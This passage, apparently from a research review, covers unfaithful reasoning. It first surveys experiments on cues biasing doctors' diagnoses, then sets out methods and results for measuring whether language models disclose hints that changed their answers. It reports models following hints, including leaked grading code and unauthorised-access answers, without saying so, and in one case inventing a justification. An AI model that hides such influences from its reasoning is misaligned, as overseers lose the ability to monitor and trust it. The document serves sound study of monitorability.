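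Later summaries can make this result look more clear-cut than it was. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) lists the experiment with 18 residents and a fall in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.39. Those accuracy figures are the second-year residents' scores divided by four, and the paper's entry omits the first-year residents.

Attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed success:

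- *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* describes 38 residents who read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, their accuracy was 0.56 on cases resembling that disease and 0.70 on cases resembling the other one.
- Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's procedure with 117 residents and found no significant effect.
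- Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no overall effect among 62 residents. Those who knew less about the findings that separate similar diseases gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times in four look-alike cases, against 0.61 times in four comparison cases. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the better-informed half showed no such tendency.

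A recent case may therefore mislead some doctors, mainly those with gaps in the relevant knowledge, but the effect did not appear in the largest of these experiments.

Details within the case have produced more consistent results. Mamede's group uses the term "salient distracting features" for findings that strongly suggest one disease when the patient has another. *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014) reports an experiment in which 72 residents diagnosed twelve cases that had such a feature near the beginning, near the end or not at all. In complex cases, the share of correct diagnoses was 0.43 without the feature, 0.18 when it came early and 0.36 when it came late. The drop for late features was not significant.

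*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 with an early distraction and to 0.17 with a late one. The wrong answers were often the ones the distraction suggested. In one case, a man with liver cirrhosis had had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which could lead some students to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer.

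Students also spent less time per word on cases with an early distraction (0.44 seconds versus 0.49), as if they had settled on an answer and stopped looking. They had been told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged this. In Mamede and colleagues' 2020 experiment, residents instead took slightly longer over cases that resembled a recent one, so the different cues may work differently.

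A rude patient is the closest clinical counterpart to the sympathetic defendant. In two experiments that Schmidt and colleagues summarise, residents received the same case with either a neutral patient or one who was, for instance, aggressive or contemptuous. Accuracy was lower with the difficult patients, dropping from 0.64 to 0.54 among 63 residents in one experiment and from 0.51 to 0.41 among 74 in the other.

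### What the doctors gave as reasons

Spamann and Klöhn reported whether judges' written reasons mentioned the cue, but none of these studies reports this for doctors. Ly and colleagues analysed test orders and diagnoses. In the Rotterdam experiments, researchers scored the diagnoses. Staal and colleagues' 2024 study used an eye-tracker, which recorded where residents looked but not why they chose an answer.

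Brewer and colleagues came closest, by telling some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and asking them to justify those answers in writing. The anchor affected these doctors as much as the others (21 and 54 percent, compared with 24 and 53). But the paper doesn't report what the doctors wrote, and Brewer and colleagues did not ask whether the doctors thought the anchor had influenced them.

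*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study that did collect doctors' thoughts about a cue. In it, 25 physicians watched videos of consultations containing complications such as a patient's poor English, emotional outbursts or an incorrect suggested diagnosis. They thought aloud, then wrote down their diagnosis and how the complications had affected their reasoning. They were most likely to dismiss the incorrect suggestion and the outbursts. They were answering a direct question about influence, so their reports can't show whether they would have mentioned the suggestion unprompted.

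The experiments therefore show that cues can change doctors' judgments, but they don't show how often doctors leave those cues out of their reasons. Written reasons might reveal especially little about why a doctor missed a test, because a doctor who never thinks of a clot never decides whether to test for one.

### Cues that deserve some weight

Clinical cues are usually harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the dice or the defendant's remorse in the courtroom experiments. A history of heart failure makes heart failure a more likely cause of breathlessness, and a doctor who ignored it would be careless. Any mistake would be in how much weight the doctor gives it.

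In one case from Mamede's experiments, the patient had stomach cancer, and the researchers added the distracting details that he smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other findings make cancer four times as likely as an ulcer, and that the added details are three times as common in ulcer patients as in cancer patients. The details should then move the odds of cancer against ulcer from 4:1 to 4:3, so cancer is still the more likely diagnosis. A resident who treats the details as ten times as common in ulcer patients arrives at 4:10 and chooses the ulcer. This resident and one who weighed the details correctly could both truthfully cite the painkillers.

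Disclosure is therefore harder to judge in medicine than in the dice experiment. A doctor may mention the heart failure in their notes, and even write that it influenced the decision, without revealing that they gave it too much weight. Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes could list symptoms instead of diagnoses, but that would also withhold a useful fact. Walsh-Blackmore argues that the problem is how doctors respond to the information, not that triage provides it.

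Partly relevant cues also make experiments harder to score. The cases came from real patients with confirmed diagnoses, but a patient described as having a family history and taking painkillers is more likely to have an ulcer. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from residents responding sensibly to what they read. Moving a detail within the file avoids most of this problem, since its position gives little evidence about the disease. In the complex cases, residents were right half as often when the distracting detail came at the beginning as when the same kind of detail came at the end.

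## How to test whether a cue moved the answer and went unmentioned

Most of the experiments on judges and doctors compared groups, because a person can't decide the same case twice as if for the first time. A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so a researcher can give it both versions of a case and see whether its answer changes.

The researcher writes paired prompts, runs each several times, checks that the cue changes more answers than chance would, and then reads the reasoning wherever the answer changed.

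### Paired prompts and repeated runs

The simplest pair of prompts differs by one sentence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland asked models to choose between two everyday options, such as two email services, and had the user mention in passing that one company lobbies against open-source projects. They first recorded which option the model chose without the aside, then used only asides that pushed against that choice, because an aside favouring it could not have produced a switch.

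Some cues need no extra text. In another test, the prompt began with worked multiple-choice examples. One version put the correct answers in random positions, and the other always put them in the same position. The reasoning in the examples never named a letter, so the position of the answers was the only systematic difference between the versions.

A long cue needs a control of equal length, because adding a lot of text can change an answer whatever the text contains. In a coding test, Duzan and Cooper Stickland hid an accusation against a software library in a long chain of facts about which company owns which. They compared the model's choice of library with its choice after an equally long chain of neutral facts, such as where a company has its headquarters.

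Repeated runs without the cue show how much the answer varies on its own. For everyday choices, researchers ran each prompt five times without the cue and kept it only if the model made the same choice at least four times. This reduced 35 scenarios to 24. For ratings from 1 to 10, they collected 20 ratings with the cue and 20 without. They counted the cue as influential only if the averages differed by at least half a point and the difference was statistically significant.

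Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero and run each prompt only once, but a single run can still be unreliable. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated a well-known hint experiment on thirty models in 2026, it found that GPT and Gemini models still gave highly variable output at temperature zero. Claude models don't accept that setting when they reason at length before answering.

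Arcuschin and colleagues also collected only one response to each version of an application, but they used hundreds or thousands of applications. With that many, answers that switch at random should do so about equally often in both directions, so an imbalance suggests that the cue changed some of the answers.

Once the effect is established, the researcher reads the reasoning in the cases where the answer switched. For answer hints, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, define a switch as a case where the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The researcher excludes cases where the answer stayed the same because they have no change to disclose and would dilute the result. This rule misses some influence, since a hint might make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

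### The score for answer hints

The most widely used score for answer hints comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). The raw score takes the cases where a model switched to the hinted option and measures how often its chain of thought disclosed the hint.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose without the hint. With the hint, 150 answers switch to the hinted option, 30 switch to another option and 320 stay the same. The model discloses the hint in its chain of thought in 45 of the 150 switches to the hinted option, so the raw score is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30.

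Some of those 150 answers would have changed without the hint, so the model had no influence to disclose in those cases. The score corrects for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options other than the original answer. The two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one received 30 switches, an average of 15 each, so about 15 of the switches to the hinted option were probably due to chance too. The hint then accounts for the other 135, or 0.9 of the 150.

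In general, let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the answer switches to the hint, and q the share on which it switches to a different option. The share of hint switches that the hint explains is α:

α = 1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)

normalised score = raw score ÷ α, up to a maximum of 1

In the example, α is 1 − 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.30) = 0.9, and the normalised score is 0.30 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. If α is zero or below, the model switches to the hinted answer no more often than it would by chance, so there is no effect to score.

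*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction, whereas *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the raw share. *Lie to Me* also gives the influence rate, the share of all hinted prompts on which the answer moved to the hint. Readers need the influence rate alongside the disclosure score, because a model with a disclosure score of 0.30 could follow almost every hint or very few.

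Dividing by α also assumes that the model never credits the hint in its reasoning for the 15 chance switches. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction of this kind gives only an upper bound on the true rate. If all 45 disclosures in the example belong to the 135 switches that the hint caused, the rate is 45 out of 135, or 0.33. If 15 of them belong to the chance switches, the rate is 30 out of 135, or 0.22. The lower bound is (raw score + α − 1) ÷ α, and the true rate could be anywhere between the two bounds.

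Asking more questions doesn't close this gap, because nobody can tell which individual switches the hint caused. The gap narrows only when chance switches are rarer. Fu and colleagues also estimate the effect of chance more directly. They run the prompt without the cue and count how often the target answer appears, so they don't need to assume that chance switches spread evenly.

### Correct hints on questions the model half knows

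The assumption of an even spread fails badly when the hint is correct. A correct hint can produce a switch only on a question that the model first got wrong, and the model may get that question right on a second attempt without the hint. When Redwood Research asked such questions again, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 15 percent correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 percent. All of these correct answers match the hinted option, so they look like switches that the hint caused.

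Suppose a model got 100 questions wrong. When a correct hint is added, 40 answers switch to the right option and 6 to other wrong options, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 40. The usual correction attributes 3 of the 40 switches to chance, which gives a disclosure rate of 12 ÷ 37 = 0.32. But if the model would have corrected 15 of the answers anyway, the hint explains only 25 switches, and the rate could be as high as 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. The usual rate would then count some questions the model solved on its own as undisclosed uses of the hint.

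Redwood Research dealt with this by running each unhinted question five times and dropping every question the model ever got right, about 41 percent of them. Scores for correct hints then rose for almost every model. But the remaining questions are harder, and Anthropic reports that models tend to disclose hints less often on harder questions, so the filter may introduce a smaller bias.

A match between the answer and the hint is stronger evidence that the hint moved the answer when the hint is wrong, especially if the question has no list of options. *CRoS* (2026) gives the example of finding the probability of exactly two heads in six coin tosses. The correct answer is 0.234375, but a block of fake metadata in the prompt gives 0.24609375. A model that answers correctly without the metadata and gives 0.24609375 with it almost certainly took the number from the metadata. On a question with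 four options, a model that switches at random from the correct answer to another option would match a wrong hint a third of the time.

### The definition for yes-or-no decisions

A loan application has no hinted option, and the researcher may not know in advance whether a cue will help or harm the applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues write two versions of each application, one that contains or emphasises the cue and one that removes or reverses it. They call the cue an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

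- **Effect.** Among the pairs in which the decision switches, significantly more switches go in one direction than in the other.
- **Silence.** The reasoning cites the cue in no more than 30 percent of the pairs that switch. A pair counts as citing the cue if either of its two responses does.

They check the first condition with McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both versions received the same decision. If b pairs switch one way and c pairs switch the other way, the statistic is:

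(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If a cue has no effect, b and c should be about equal and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs, approving 60 applicants only when the cue is present and 25 only when it is absent. The effect is (60 − 25) ÷ 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points, and the statistic is 35² ÷ 85 = 14.4. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about 1.5 times in 10,000.

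That is strong evidence about a single cue, but a researcher who tests 100 harmless cues at the usual 5 percent level should expect about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of cues. With 100 cues the threshold becomes 0.05 percent, and the result in the example is still significant. It would not be with more than about 340 cues.

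Suppose the reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of the 85 pairs that switched. That is 12 percent, well under the limit for the second condition, so the cue counts as an unverbalized bias.

The 12 percent probably understates how often the model disclosed a real influence, since some of the 85 switches were random. The surplus in one direction suggests that the cue caused at least 35 of them. If all 10 mentions of the cue were in those 35, the model disclosed it 29 percent of the time, just under the 30 percent cutoff for counting a cue as unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues chose that cutoff partly to allow for grading errors. They report that its exact value matters little, because models tend to mention a given cue either very often or hardly at all.

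The test for an effect can also miss a cue that sways answers in opposite directions. If a cue helps 60 applicants and harms 60 others, the statistic is zero, even though the cue decided 120 cases. Someone who suspects this pattern would need to test the two groups separately.

### Searching for cues nobody has proposed

Researchers usually test cues that they already suspect, such as gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for others, using language models to propose the cues, rewrite the applications and read the reasoning:

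1. The software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and lists features that might affect a decision. It never sees the tested model's answers, so it can't fit its suggestions to the results.
2. For each suggested cue, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application, removing it and recognising it in reasoning. Another model then checks whether the rewritten applications differ in anything besides the cue. This check eliminated 42 percent of the candidates.
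3. The tested model decides the original applications. The software drops any cue that the reasoning already cites more than 30 percent of the time.
4. The tested model decides both versions of 20 applications from each group, and the number doubles at each later stage. A grading model reads the reasoning in the pairs that switched, and the software again drops cues that the reasoning cites too often.
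5. After each stage, the software runs McNemar's test and decides whether to stop testing the cue or continue with more applications.

Checking the results after every stage increases the chance of a false positive, so the early stages require stronger evidence. With 100 cues, the statistic has to exceed about 12 once the model has decided all the applications, but about 48 when it has decided only a quarter of them. The software also stops testing a cue if its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1 percent. Together these rules reduce the number of runs by about a third.

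To check that the search works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular features. They told it to hide the bias in half of the 80 test cases and to state it openly in the other half. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the grading model misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a reference to the cue. A bias that a model follows on instruction is probably easier to find than one that shifts approvals by three points, so the success rate may be lower for biases that weren't instructed.

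Five runs of the search on one model's loan decisions all found an effect of gender, but only four found an effect of English proficiency. A single search that finds nothing is therefore not good evidence that a model is unbiased.

The search can only test cues that a language model proposes. It also depends on rewriting that changes only the cue, and some of the rewritten applications were odd, such as one that made an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu. If the tested model reacts to the unusual combination of name and religion rather than to the religion itself, the search will identify the wrong cue.

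### Detection rate and G-mean

The detection rate is the share of cue-driven changes in which a grading model finds the cue's influence in the reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland told their grading model, which was based on GPT-5, which cue to look for, but not whether the answer had changed. Someone monitoring a model in everyday use wouldn't know which cue to look for, so the detection rate is likely to be lower.

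Detection rate has an obvious flaw as a measure of monitoring, because a grading model that labels every transcript "influenced" scores 100 percent. Catching this requires a second number, specificity, which is the share of unaffected cases that the grading model correctly leaves unflagged. Detection rate is another name for sensitivity, the share of affected cases that it flags. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the two:

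G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

In the example with 500 questions, sensitivity is 0.30 before any correction for chance. Suppose the grading model also flags 14 of the 350 answers that did not switch to the hint. Specificity is then 336 ÷ 350 = 0.96, and the G-mean is √(0.30 × 0.96), or about 0.54.

A grading model that always answers "influenced" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is √(1 × 0) = 0. One that never answers "influenced" also scores 0. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would give both models 0.5. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to evaluate monitors that look for errors in reasoning. This is reasonable as long as readers remember that guessing scores 0.5.

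Researchers often report the squared G-mean and split specificity into two parts. One covers prompts where the cue was present but the answer did not change. The other covers prompts with no cue, where the researchers falsely tell the grading model there was one. For casual asides in everyday choices, Duzan and Cooper Stickland report a detection rate of 0.162 and specificities of 0.971 and 0.994. The squared G-mean is 0.162 × √(0.971 × 0.994) = 0.159. Both specificities are close to 1, so the score is low almost entirely because the grading model missed cases where the cue influenced the answer.

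Papers use similar names for slightly different formulas. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first divides the detection rate by a chance factor like α, which raises the score. Fu and colleagues also use a chance factor but leave out the specificity for prompts with no cue.

Specificity also depends on more than the quality of the grading model. In one version of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's coding test, the user told the model which software library to use and why, and asked it not to mention the reason. The grading model found the influence in 94 percent of the answers that switched. It also flagged all 15 answers that did not switch, which would make specificity, and therefore the G-mean, zero. Duzan and Cooper Stickland did not report a score because 15 cases are too few. They also note that a model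 given such an instruction may describe it in its reasoning without following it.

### Mention, use and disagreement between graders

All these scores depend on what counts as disclosure. Suppose a model writes "The user thinks it's A, but that isn't evidence" in its reasoning and then answers A. Arcuschin and colleagues would count this as citing the cue. Redwood Research requires the reasoning both to mention the cue and to depend on it, so it would not count this sentence. Luo and colleagues also exclude reasoning that argues against the cue.

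The standard for counting a cue as detected can vary within a single study. Duzan and Cooper Stickland counted the pattern of answer positions as detected if the reasoning mentioned it at all, even to dismiss it as a coincidence. For everyday choices, they required the reasoning to attribute the choice at least partly to the aside or to the user's wishes.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the grading method affects the measured disclosure rate. Young collected 10,276 transcripts in which one of twelve models had switched its answer to match a wrong hint, and graded them all in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns found disclosure in 74.4 percent. The rate rose to 82.6 percent when a panel of three language models also voted on the transcripts the search had not matched. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the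 answer, found disclosure in 69.7 percent.

The table compares the search plus panel with Sonnet for each type of hint.

| Hint | Transcripts | Disclosed, search plus panel | Disclosed, Sonnet | Only search plus panel finds disclosure | Only Sonnet finds disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
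| An answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Information from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Leaked grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |

The search plus panel and Sonnet give nearly the same overall result when the cue is leaked grading code, but differ by 43 points when it is the user's opinion. Models apparently often repeat the user's opinion without presenting it as a reason, so the result depends on whether repeating it counts as acknowledging the cue. The choice of grader also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the twelve with the search plus panel, but seventh with Sonnet.

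Two grading models can also disagree when given the same instructions. Redwood Research describes a transcript from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The prompt contained leaked grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a legal guardian. In its chain of thought, R1 argued for respecting the patient's refusal, noted several times that the code accepted B, wavered, and settled on respecting the refusal. Its visible response then chose B and defended it without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had disclosed the hint, and the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it hadn't. Both readings are defensible, since the chain of thought mentions the code repeatedly but never clearly concludes that the code should decide the answer.

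Researchers check grading models against people, usually with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Arcuschin and colleagues' paper, two authors labelled 100 samples and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. The grading model used in the search had a kappa of 0.67 with their consensus. It tended to find citations of a cue where the people did not, so the search is more likely to miss a bias than to report a false one.

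Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared their grading model with a human reader on 120 cases, and the two agreed on 106 (kappa 0.73). In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the grading model found influence and the person didn't, mostly because the reasoning discussed the cue and then dismissed it. They also regraded the everyday choices with four other combinations of model and instructions. The original grading model had detected 16 percent of the switches, and 27 percent were detected by at least one of the five graders. Errors by a single grader therefore can't explain most of the missed influence, though a different choice of grader could still change a published rate considerably.

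### Summaries in place of the full reasoning

Redwood Research had only summaries of the reasoning for the newer Claude models and every GPT and Gemini model it tested. It warns against comparing scores based on these summaries with scores based on full chains of thought. A closed model could score lower than an open one just because the summaries left out mentions of the hints.

Comparisons within one model are safer because the same summariser handles both conditions, but it still has to preserve mentions equally well in each. It will probably keep a long passage about a wrong hint, but might drop a brief reference to a correct one. Summarising alone would then make the model appear to mention wrong hints more often than correct ones.

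## Hints that name an answer

Researchers have run the paired test most often with answer hints on multiple-choice questions, where a switch to the hinted option is easy to count. Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The prompt either began with worked examples whose correct answer was always A or included a user's mention of the answer they favoured. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

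The models still wrote step-by-step explanations for their answers. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, models of that generation produced this reasoning after the fact and did not mention the cues. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were not reasoning models, so the result left open whether a model trained to write a long chain of thought would mention the cues more often.

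### Six hints and two reasoning models

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They took questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To each question they added one of six hints:

- The user or a Stanford professor favours an option.
- An earlier turn of the conversation shows the model already choosing an option.
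- A black square marks the correct option in ten worked examples, then marks an option in the real question.
- Metadata attached to the question includes an answer.
- Grading code, apparently leaked, accepts only one option.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, gives it an answer and leaves it to decide whether to use it.

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. But for the group of hints that includes unauthorised access, Claude disclosed 41 percent and R1 only 19 percent. A person monitoring a model would probably most want to hear about the hints in this group.

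Anthropic reports that, in the study Chen and colleagues did there, chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that disclosed it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

Chen and colleagues also trained models to exploit hints by rewarding them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2 percent of the time. Anthropic illustrates the result with a question about which food or condition increases cancer risk, where the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint.

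A separate experiment rewarded Claude only for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. Disclosure of hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA. Anthropic cautions that none of the test questions was hard enough to force a model to reason in writing, so disclosure might be higher on harder tasks.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

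A few months earlier, Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models, which also write out steps when asked but lack the same training. They used seven cues and counted disclosure only if the model described how the cue had changed its answer. The table shows the results for four of them.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek R1 | Best ordinary model |
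|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer planted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 came from the same base model. R1 disclosed the professor's opinion 59 percent of the time and V3 disclosed it 7 percent of the time, so the difference must come from their later training.

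Reasoning models had no advantage when the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" All the models changed some answers, but almost none gave the user's doubt as the reason. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes it more acceptable for a model to cite a professor than to admit it gave in to a user.

They also suggest that ordinary models are less open because developers often train them with a reward model, a second network that scores the whole response, including the steps. A response that says "the professor chose B, so I'll go with B" may score lower than a confident derivation of B. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, so it did much less to favor steps that look good.

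Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding ties, it preferred the response that hid the cue 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which reasoning model wrote the pair. Some prompts had asked the model not to be swayed, so admitting the cue's influence would have shown that it disobeyed, which could explain the preference. But GPT-4o also preferred responses that hid the professor and black square cues, whose prompts made no such request. It is therefore plausible that the developers' reward models favored hiding the cue, though GPT-4o is only a stand-in for them.

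### Twelve open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network, so researchers can usually read the full chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested twelve of these models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. By Claude Sonnet 4's classification, the overall disclosure rate was about 70 percent, but rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

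A rough estimate of how often a model's users would encounter an unmentioned influence is the share of hinted prompts on which the model followed the hint, multiplied by the share of those cases in which it did not disclose doing so.

| Model | Follows the hint | Discloses it when it does | Follows without disclosing, as a share of all hinted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16% |
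| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has the worst disclosure rate of the twelve, but it follows hints half as often as Qwen3.5-27B, so the two follow a hint without disclosing it on about the same share of hinted prompts. (The last column is approximate, because the disclosure rates omit 186 cases in which the only hint was the order of the options.)

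A model's size is a poor predictor of how often it discloses a hint. Across all twelve models, size explains only about 7 percent of the variation in disclosure rates. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have about the same number of parameters, but their rates differ by 25 percentage points.

How often a model discloses a hint depends on the type of hint. The models mentioned social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, least often and hints that involved breaking rules most often, although Young had expected the subtler hints to go unmentioned most often. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the grading hint in 96.4 percent of cases but the professor's opinion in only 24.2 percent, so an average over hint types can hide a very low disclosure rate for one of them.

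### What the visible answer leaves out

Most people who use a reasoning model read its answer and skip the chain of thought, if they can see it at all. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same experiment and searched the answers and the chains of thought separately for words associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appear | Share of 10,506 cases |
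|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The professor's opinion was the most openly acknowledged hint on this measure. It was acknowledged in both texts in 58.8 percent of cases and in neither in 2.4 percent. Sonnet, reading the same experiment, had ranked it among the least disclosed. The two rankings conflict because the word search counts any reference to the professor as an acknowledgment.

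Young's examples show several ways in which a hint can go unmentioned. In one, R1 wrote in its chain of thought on a question about diabetes and urinary catheters that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B, but then followed the hint to option D. In its visible answer, R1 justified D by stating that diabetic patients pass more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter, an argument that does not appear in the chain of thought.

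Such inventions are less common than answers that give no reasons. In most cases from the models with the largest gaps, the visible answer was a single letter. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B never used a hint-related word in its 819 influenced answers, but a model that replies only "C" also leaves out its medical or legal reasoning. The 55.4 percent figure shows fairly well what a reader of the answers would miss, but not how often models conceal hints specifically. To measure that, researchers would have to ask for reasons in the visible answer and check whether the model gave other reasons but left out the hint.

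The word search is also crude. Its list includes "source", "pattern", "evaluation" and "consistent", which could easily appear in thousands of words about a science question, and it misses any paraphrase. The 11.8 percent with no acknowledgment in either text could therefore be too high or too low. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) also presents evidence that an unmentioned hint can still change the answer through the chain of thought, so a missing acknowledgment doesn't mean that the written reasoning played no part.

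### Whether the test still works on recent models

While other researchers extended the hint test, Anthropic concluded that the test was becoming less useful. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on how it had tested the model. Anthropic wrote in the card that Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all". When Opus 4 did follow hints, it disclosed them about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had.

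Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* went further, stating that the company had no viable test of faithfulness because the old tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly observed. Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be reasonably faithful, partly because a review of transcripts from late in training had found nothing clearly misleading. But such a review can catch only reasoning that conflicts with what the model does later in the same transcript. The paired test exists because the review would miss a hint that changed the answer but left no trace in the transcript.

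Redwood Research's replication contradicts the claim that recent models scarcely use hints. All thirty models it tested (ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight) still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed them less than the older ones that Chen and colleagues had tested, but far more than "essentially not at all" suggests. An automated research system ran the experiments, and a person chose nearly all of them and checked the results. That person estimated about an 85 percent chance that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

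The results also suggest how Anthropic could have gone wrong, since a developer who tried a few wrong opinions on easy questions would see very little effect. Models follow wrong hints much less often than correct ones, and the type of hint matters a lot. A user's wrong opinion had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but leaked grading code still had a strong one, and the model followed a misplaced black square on 24 percent of the questions where it could have. Almost every model also followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU.

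I think Anthropic was right that its models had become harder to sway but wrong to infer that the test had nothing left to measure. Fabien Roger, a researcher at the company, pointed out the mistake, and Redwood Research expected Anthropic to correct the system cards.

### Correct hints and wrong ones

All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap is partly due to Redwood Research's scoring. Its grading model counted a hint as disclosed only if the reasoning depended on it, which is hard to establish when a model also gives a sound derivation of the correct answer. Counting any mention of the hint reduced the gap to 21 points. Separately, dropping the questions that models sometimes got right without help reduced it to 19. Every model still showed a gap after either change, although each had few questions on which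 a correct hint could change its answer.

Cornish and Rogers found an even larger difference with R1 on 445 logic puzzles. *Lie to Me* reports that R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in their study but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

A likely reason is that a model given a correct hint can often find a real argument for the hinted option, and that argument seems sufficient without mentioning the hint. Arguments for a wrong option tend to have flaws, so the model has to cite the professor or the answer key to justify its choice. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, make models look more open about using hints than they would with correct ones.

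A model that hides its reliance on a hint can mislead people even when the hint is correct. For example, a doctor might tell a model her diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. If the model adopts her diagnosis and presents it as its own conclusion, she will think she has independent confirmation when she doesn't.

### Low disclosure in recent GPT models

In the thirty-model replication, GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed, but the newer GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The GPT-5.6 models also had some of the highest rates of following wrong hints.

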